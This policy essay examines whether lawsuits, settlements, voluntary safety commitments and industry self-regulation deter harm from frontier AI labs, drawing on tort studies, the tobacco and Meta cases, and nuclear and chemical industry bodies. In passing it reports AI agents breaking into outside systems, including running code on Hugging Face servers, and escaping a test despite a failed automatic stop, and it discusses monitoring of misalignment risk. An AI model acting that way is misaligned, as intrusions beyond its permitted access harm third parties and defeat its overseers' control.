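The last row counts against the view that lawsuits cause most improvements. OpenAI repaired its controls, and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests, without a prominent suit from any victim of a break-in. Publicity or the labs' own alarm was apparently enough to make them act afterward, but not to prevent the break-ins.

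### Where researchers could compare companies with and without liability

Older industries offer better tests because lawmakers or judges sometimes changed liability for some companies but not others. The companies whose liability stayed the same show roughly what would have happened without the change.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) compares toxic emissions from subsidiaries affected and unaffected by a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge some parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection, because the companies spent less on pollution control rather than because they produced more. This is good evidence that companies respond to a change in what they expect to pay.

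Anna Alberini and David Austin tested strict liability more directly in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) and an earlier paper. They compared accidental spills of toxic chemicals in US states that held polluters strictly liable for contaminated sites with spills in states that required proof of negligence. They did not find a uniform fall in spills under strict liability, perhaps partly because small firms, which could not pay for a large clean-up, did more of the risky work in the strict states.

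Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) had already found signs of such avoidance in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*. They studied industries where workers faced hazards that cause disease many years later, and estimated that attempts to escape liability raised the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Strict liability can thus change how an industry arranges its risks without reducing them.

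Small aircraft give the clearest evidence against liability. A 1994 federal law barred most suits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared aircraft before and after they reached that age, and estimated that the chance of an accident fell by roughly 14%. Owners retired older aircraft, made fewer night flights and filed more flight plans, apparently because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. However, the finding is mostly about the care owners take. A manufacturer can do little to redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years earlier, so the comparison cannot show whether liability made new aircraft safer.

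Evidence from medicine is mixed. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They found that complications that good hospital care usually prevents gradually became more common in these states, relative to states that had not introduced limits.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) found a different result in *Defensive Medicine*. Active-duty American service members cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Frakes and Gruber compared how doctors treated the two groups, using hospital closures that sent some patients to civilian doctors. Immunity from suits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So doctors who feared suits seem to have ordered some treatment that did not help patients.

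The two results are compatible because soldiers and their families share a hospital's equipment, staff training and infection control, so a comparison between them would miss any effect of liability on those precautions. A statewide limit on damages affects the shared precautions too, and the decline that Zabinski and Black found was gradual, as one would expect if hospitals were slowly investing less in them. Most of a lab's important precautions, such as monitoring and network barriers, also protect everyone at once, so the study of damage limits is the better guide to labs.

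### The dispute over product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubted that suits against manufacturers are worth their cost. They argued that makers of widely sold products already have to satisfy customers and regulators, so the threat of suits may add little safety. They found little statistical evidence that suits had made products such as cars and small aircraft safer. But they estimated that getting a dollar to a victim takes about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses, and manufacturers raise their prices to cover both.

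John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a shortage of good studies is not evidence that liability has no effect, that customers often cannot see a product's dangers, and that regulators miss many of those dangers. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their scepticism was still justified, because those who want an expensive system should have to show that it works.

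The case against product liability is weaker for chatbots than for cars, because cars must meet federal safety standards whether or not anyone sues, while American chatbots face few comparable rules. Polinsky and Shavell thought liability could be unnecessary partly because regulators were already at work, so their argument does not support leaving labs alone or relying on liability in place of regulation.

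### Tobacco after forty-four years

An American smoker first sued a cigarette company in 1954. For about four decades, the companies paid smokers almost nothing. They outspent the plaintiffs, got the few verdicts against them overturned, and argued that smokers had chosen the risk.

Lawsuits by state governments made tobacco companies more likely to have to pay. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. These claims did not depend on what any individual smoker knew. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed with 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. The other four states had already settled separately for a total of around $40 billion.

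The companies immediately raised the price of a pack by about 45 cents. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, though higher taxes and anti-smoking campaigns also helped. Litigation changed the industry, but far too late to deter the people who ran it in the 1950s. At the 15% return in the earlier worked example, a dollar due in 44 years costs a company about a fifth of a cent today.

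### The Meta settlement of August 2026

Social media companies faced serious legal consequences sooner. A group of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with about 50 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal within hours, as Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports.

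*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the settlement's main terms, several of which become stricter if competitors accept similar ones.

| Subject | Meta alone | If major competitors join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s, which only a parent can lift | Two hours | One hour |
| Night-time block, which only a parent can lift | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
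| Notifications | Off at night and in school hours by default | Same |
| Harmful content | Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours | Same |
| Oversight | Independent auditor, who can report to the states | Same |
| Payment over ten years | About $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Most of the Meta settlement's terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last only five unless competitors sign up, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). Texas made a separate agreement worth up to $1 billion.

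Whether the money is large depends on the comparison. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta had calculated it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion if it lost. The guaranteed payment is less than 1% of that, and about ten weeks' profit at the rate Meta was earning in mid-2026. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom called the sum "hardly a body blow", and Meta's shares rose on the news. Investors may have feared something much worse, so the rise does not prove that the settlement did Meta no harm.

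The changes to the apps matter more for deterrence. Sharma (2026), in *Two Reasons Meta’s Settlement with State Attorneys General is a Win*, argues that the two-hour limit will affect few teenagers, citing a 2023 Gallup survey in which they averaged 1.2 hours a day on Facebook and Instagram together. Researchers led by the paediatrician Dimitri Christakis reached a similar conclusion in the medical journal *JAMA* in November, using phone records from 1,803 American teenagers covering 2020 to 2025. According to Segye Ilbo's *청소년 SNS 이용 제한, 5개 플랫폼으로 확대해야*, the limit would have affected 7.7% of these teenagers if it had applied to Meta's two apps alone, and 63.1% if it had also covered Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

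The night block looks more useful, since 77.8% of the teenagers who used Meta's apps were on them between midnight and 6 am at some point. All these figures are projections from old behaviour, and teenagers may switch to other apps or get round the rules. Christakis also serves as an expert witness in social media cases, according to naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną*, but the gap between 7.7% and 63.1% is wide enough that the main point probably holds. KIRO 7's *Meta settlement may fail to curb teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta's apps account for only about a fifth of teenagers' time on social media, and a settlement with one company cannot bind the others.

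The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but need not follow the auditor's other advice (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The states will apparently have to keep the audits confidential. The deal also leaves endless scrolling in place. But Engstrom thinks some of these changes would have been hard to win through legislation, and few American regulators have as much access to a technology company.

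Meta was also under pressure from pending legislation in California. James Steyer, who heads the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credits the settlement to that legislation and the damaging evidence at the trial, and treats it as proof that the prospect of paying real money works. He is probably right that the prospect mattered, but it came from states that could seek penalties for millions of violations, after three years of litigation. Individual victims have won far less. The California verdict against Meta and YouTube was for $6 million, and Meta later agreed to pay two teenagers a total of $7 million, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

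### Companies that offend again

If settlements deter well, companies that have signed one should rarely need another. Meta, however, accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion in connection with breaches of it. Shareholders then sued the directors for ignoring the 2012 order and settled on the second day of trial. LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta* reports that the company's insurance was likely to cover the cost, in which case the directors would have paid little or nothing.

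In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion for collecting data on people's faces without permission (Income Magazine, *Meta va plăti 1,4 miliarde de dolari într-un acord cu statul Texas*). Together with the sum from the 2019 case and the guaranteed part of the August 2026 settlement, that comes to $18.6 billion, or about 15 weeks' profit at the 2026 rate. Only the 2019 case is a clear repeat of a problem that Meta had promised to fix. The Texas case also concerned privacy, but the facial recognition began in 2011, before the FTC order. The 2026 settlement, over teenagers, was mostly about the design of the apps.

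Prosecutors have had similar trouble with deferred prosecution agreements, under which they suspend criminal charges while a company pays a penalty, reforms itself and obeys the law for a set period. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. This shows that a first settlement often fails to prevent another offence. It doesn't measure how well first settlements worked, because very large companies have more chances to break the law and prosecutors may watch known offenders more closely.

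Boeing's case is closer to a safety failure. In January 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, the company entered a three-year agreement worth over $2.5 billion on a charge of deceiving regulators about the plane. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and the criminal fine was $244 million. Two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper compliance programme. A judge rejected a negotiated guilty plea, and in 2025 the two sides made a $1.1 billion deal that spared Boeing a trial.

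Boeing's first agreement ran for almost its full term before the blowout led prosecutors to declare it broken. The agreement may still have had some effect, since Boeing might have behaved worse without it. But an official who settles with a lab after a break-in should not expect a payment and a promise to be enough. Someone also has to check the lab's systems during the agreement, as the auditor is supposed to do at Meta.

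### Which findings apply to frontier labs

Harm to chatbot users resembles the cases researchers have studied, because it is frequent and usually traceable. OpenAI's parental controls came much sooner than anything comparable in the tobacco litigation. Meta's experience suggests that a lab will add parental controls quite readily but needs heavier pressure before it gives up features that keep people using its product. Character.AI's ban on chats with minors is a partial exception.

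The aircraft study is a poor guide here. Pilots can protect themselves by flying less at night, and losing the right to sue gave them a reason to do so. A distressed 16-year-old is unlikely to respond to a limit on a chatbot maker's liability by taking more care with the chatbot.

The pollution studies are the closest comparison for break-ins by agents, because in both cases the harm falls on strangers and is often hard to trace. Akey and Appel's finding suggests that labs would take more care if they expected to pay more. But Congress had created the clean-up liability by statute, and companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. In the United States, labs have no equivalent duty to report their agents' intrusions. The findings of Alberini and Austin and of Ringleb and Wiggins also suggest that a lab could respond to strict liability by moving its most dangerous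 tests to a small contractor with few assets.

These studies can't show whether liability would prevent a catastrophe. Researchers measured liability's effects by counting thousands of spills, aircraft accidents and hospital complications. If five labs each ran the 0.1% yearly risk in the earlier example, a disaster would happen about once every 200 years, and a decade of accident records would not reveal whether a law had halved that risk. Officials would instead have to check whether the labs had taken the precautions that make such a disaster less likely.

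## Testing reliance on responsible companies

A lab may still take care for its own reasons when lawsuits are too weak to deter it. President Trump's policy depends heavily on that possibility.

### The case for trusting the labs

Labs know their systems better than officials do, and they can test a new version months before outsiders see it. Trump made a similar point to reporters on 29 September 2026, saying that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

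Companies can also act faster than a legislature. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models within a week of the failed automatic stop on 20 September. Congress began studying the subject years ago and has passed no comparable law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

A lab that causes a scandal may lose customers and market value, too. When preparing to go public, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that errors by autonomous models could do real damage and that it might face large, unpredictable legal claims. In the 2023 Marketplace interview *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury accepted that companies want to limit harm because people avoid harmful products, but she compared leaving the job to them to asking oil and gas companies to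 solve climate change.

The case for trusting companies is weak because the people who know about a danger may not be the ones who make the decisions. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, while executives pressed for faster testing. A public promise can strengthen the position of cautious staff if breaking it would have consequences for the company.

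### What a promise must do to replace enforcement

Suppose the bakery with the delivery vans asks the government to drop compulsory brake inspections and accept a promise instead. If it promises only to take brake safety seriously, nobody can show that it has broken its word. If it promises that a mechanic will check every van each 10,000 kilometres, a breach can be shown, but someone independent still needs to look at the mechanic's records. If that person finds missed checks and nothing follows, the bakery saves money by missing more of them, so a breach must carry a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or expulsion from a trade body. Even then, a rival bakery that has promised nothing can charge less, and its vans still endanger cyclists.

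A promise can therefore replace enforcement only if it has specific terms, outside verification and a penalty for breach, and covers every firm that could cause the harm. A promise that doesn't meet these conditions may still be useful to plaintiffs, who can cite it as evidence of what a careful company would do, as the parents of Bowen Wan did with OpenAI's Model Spec.

### The White House commitments of 2023

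In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight safety commitments to the Biden White House. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) from theft.

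*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

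The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages here, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one is possible, since the other five companies scored at most two-thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

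These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The scoring could also be generous. Most companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they had no models that produced any. The scores also don't show whether the promise changed a company's behaviour.

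The 2023 commitments do badly on the four tests. Wang and colleagues found much of the wording too vague to interpret consistently. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies and no penalty for breaking the commitments, and xAI never signed them.

### The Seoul commitments and the policies that followed

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 made a stronger promise. Each would publish a safety policy and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Sixteen companies signed at the time, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and others joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, eight of which had not published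 a policy, including all three Chinese companies. The five main American labs all published one, as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from choices that at least one competitor had made differently. In a separate assessment by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Anthropic again did best, with a B-, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

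OpenAI and Anthropic scored far higher on the 2023 commitments than on their safety policies because the two assessments measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit if there was minimal public evidence that a company had taken a promised step. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a policy would meet the standards of a mature, high-risk industry, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They judged only the documents, so a lab's behavior could be better or worse than its score suggests.

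No company scored even 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, but the criticism of the policies' wording matters more than the scores. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for the most important steps, including a pause in development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. As a result, an outsider who suspects a breach would often be unable to prove it.

Labs can also rewrite the policies. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy, which was not to train a more dangerous model unless it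 had adequate safeguards ready. It argued that its stopping would not help if less careful developers kept going.

That argument is reasonable. If one lab stops and four continue, the public gains little and may lose the influence of the most careful company. But it also means that a unilateral promise can guarantee little. The lab will have the most reason to drop its promise when competition is fiercest, which is also when outsiders most need the lab to keep it.

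California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, as Stelling and colleagues explain, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is small compared with the $60 million precaution in the earlier example. It also gives labs a reason to write vaguer policies, unless the state specifies what a policy must contain.

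### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and six executives signed a one-page agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control.

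The accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
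| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | Team formed by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the work must be finished |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that faults are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

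The promise about hacking is the most specific. If another agent breaks into another company, the signatory will clearly have failed to prevent what it promised to prevent. The other promises are harder to test because each company writes its own minimum standards and can meet them by setting them low.

The accord would still add some oversight at several labs. These are the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the labs' 2025 policies on the three kinds of oversight closest to the accord's.

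| Lab | External review | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |

For Google, xAI and Meta, an outside auditor and a board committee would be a substantial change from their earlier promises. Even Anthropic's policy only required outside reviewers to check whether staff had followed procedure, while an auditor under the accord is supposed to judge whether the controls work.

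The value of the audits depends on the auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, regards this as a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by an executive at another audit firm, warns that without rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both writers work for companies that stand to gain from such rules, but a similar concern led Congress to create a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, after Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. California has passed a law to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but the accord has no equivalent. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's directors, and nobody is required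 to publish them.

The accord provides no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal replied at a hearing the next day that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop large models, have not signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese lab.

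In a partial defence published by the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) values the flexibility of self-regulation and points out that the FTC might be able to enforce companies' public promises. If a signatory falsely claimed to have a working independent audit, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. This partly answers Blumenthal, but the agency must show that a statement was misleading, which is difficult when the promise is to have "robust" controls, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. Duball also noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

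Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same elements. As of early December, none of the companies' agreed deadlines had arrived. If the companies meet them, legislators will be able to see which controls are practical before making any compulsory.

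### Meta's earlier attempt to govern itself

Khan objects that the public has seen this before. She writes that while Meta was building its own oversight system, from about 2018, it was concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers, and that this evidence came out only when cases reached juries.

Meta's best-known institution is its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that began hearing cases in 2020. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but it can only recommend changes to general policy, and it does not control how Meta designs its apps. The lawsuits over harm to teenagers were largely about design, so the board could have decided all of its own cases well without preventing that harm.

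This example shows that a genuinely independent and well-qualified body can still be of little use because the company decides what it may examine. Under the accord, an auditor who could inspect a lab's released chatbot but not its internal tests would have missed nearly all of the 2026 break-ins. The example does not prove, however, that the labs will conceal evidence.

### The Paris call

In November 2026 several governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a French-led declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious problems and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would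 enforce the promises.

The declaration goes further than the accord in one useful way, by covering warnings to others about incidents. But Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such statements do not work without regulators to follow up. He said anyone who doubts this should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge.

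### Labs that have held back

Promises are easy to make, so a lab gives better evidence of responsibility when it gives something up. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company can also drop a version for commercial reasons, not only for safety.

Anthropic's decision later that month is a clearer example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted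 the delay. If so, Anthropic slowed its own work before any harm had occurred, without a lawsuit or regulator requiring it to.

Even so, the benefit to the public may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. The postponement is short because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and a pause at one lab does not slow the others. The model of AI progress behind the estimate could be badly wrong, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten before the postponement came close to the length of the delay. The estimate also excludes any benefit from Anthropic using the time to improve its security.

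### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

Anthropic had also let outsiders check one of its most important claims, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Anthropic made the claim in a risk report, and METR published its review of the argument on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the main reason to think Anthropic's models were safe in July will weaken as its models become more capable.

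Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a review that criticised it. Examples omitted from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A lab that scores well on published documents, as Anthropic does in the compliance studies, can therefore have weaknesses that only an outsider with access would find. No American law requires a lab to give METR that access, so a lab that expected a worse verdict could refuse.

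### Why labs find it hard to slow down together

A lab that pauses alone loses business to its competitors, and in the earlier worked example that loss was more than three times the cost of the precaution. The obvious solution is for all the labs to pause together. *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Amodei called for a slower pace in September and that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Huang, whose company sells chips to all of them, called their fears a distraction.

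American antitrust law makes a joint pause risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each lab may decide for itself to slow down, even if it hopes that others will follow. But an agreement to slow down could violate the Act, because customers would get worse products than they would have under competition, as they would if carmakers agreed to delay new models.

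A safety motive may not be a defence for labs that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of it. Labs could argue that a shared testing standard is different, since courts often accept technical standards that help customers. They would find it much harder to defend an agreement simply to build less capable models.

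On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public statements of a shared opinion are weak evidence of one. But private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so the suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Crowell & Moring warns that the accord may also raise antitrust concerns, because the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

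Altman has said that safety work does not have to wait for the antitrust waiver that Amodei has requested. Khan sees that request as part of a plan to let the companies police themselves. She has reason to be wary, since competitors who meet to discuss slowing down could also use the meetings to protect their profits or exclude smaller rivals. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the antitrust experts who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what labs may discuss.

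A law requiring every lab to wait would avoid the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Labs that sincerely want to slow down have a reason to ask for regulation, since some of what they want is hard to achieve lawfully without it.

### Self-regulation in chemical plants

Two older industries also tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American chemical industry's main trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and openness towards neighbours. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did not expel companies for ignoring the codes.

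Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using factories' reported toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

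*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, also found that plants owned by members of the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership had reduced the likelihood of accidents at plants by about two-thirds.

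The difference may be due to who suffers. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, so members had good reasons to follow the codes on accidents. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Break-ins by AI agents also mostly harm outsiders, so labs are likely to keep promises to protect their models from theft better than promises to stop their models from breaking into other people's systems.

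### Self-regulation in nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American companies that ran nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its inspectors, many borrowed from other operators, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The chief executives see one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a company with poor grades may have to pay more for insurance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in how operators ran their plants during the 1980s.

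Operators had a strong common interest in safety, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed reactors everywhere, but that interest was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a severely critical report, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's authority depended on the NRC, since an operator that ignored its peers could expect to face the regulator.

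INPO passes the four tests that the AI commitments mostly fail. It has detailed standards and trained inspectors, poor performance is expensive, and every operator is a member. But its success is only a partial guide for AI. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival, and share what they learned about safety without giving away a commercial advantage. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret.

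Those differences make a regulator more important for AI than it was for reactors. The labs could turn the accord into a body like INPO, with shared standards and inspectors who visit every company. But they would need legal permission to cooperate so closely, and the inspectors would need an agency to call on when a lab ignored them. The NRC could close Peach Bottom because its owner needed a federal licence to run it, whereas a lab needs no such licence to run the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

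## Strengthening liability before adding other controls

A legislature can try to make lawsuits work better before it adds a new system of control. Each reform changes one quantity in the deterrence formula: the chance that a lab pays, the damages, the assets that victims can reach, or the delay. Changing only one often achieves little. The lab in the first worked example skipped a $60 million precaution against $200 million of harm because it had only a 10% chance of having to pay. The table adds three reforms to that case one at a time. The probabilities are invented, and the delay remains five years.

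| Law | Traced | Sued | Found liable | Expected payment, in today's money | Takes the $60 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreformed | 50% | 40% | 50% | $10 million | No |
| Strict liability | 50% | 40% | 90% | $18 million | No |
| Strict liability and easier suits | 50% | 80% | 90% | $36 million | No |
| Strict liability, easier suits and compulsory notice to victims | 100% | 80% | 90% | $72 million | Yes |

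Strict liability nearly doubles the expected payment because victims no longer have to prove carelessness, but half the victims still don't know whom to sue. The lab takes the precaution only when it must also tell victims what its agents did. That duty is itself a small regulation, so reformed liability for break-ins probably needs at least one rule that applies before anyone sues.

### Making it worthwhile to sue

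Statutory damages are sums that a plaintiff can claim without proving the size of the loss. A 2008 Illinois law lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 when a company collects data on their faces or fingerprints without consent. Few plaintiffs could have proved a loss, yet Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit under that law.

Copyright law works similarly. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading their books from pirate sites, and about a year later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. This is the best evidence that a lab will pay quickly when the law sets a price for each violation and many victims can sue together.

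Break-ins usually have far fewer victims. At $3,000 for each of the 41 Hugging Face servers on which OpenAI's agents ran code, damages would be $123,000. A legislature would have to set a much higher sum for each intrusion, which would risk punishing trivial incidents too heavily.

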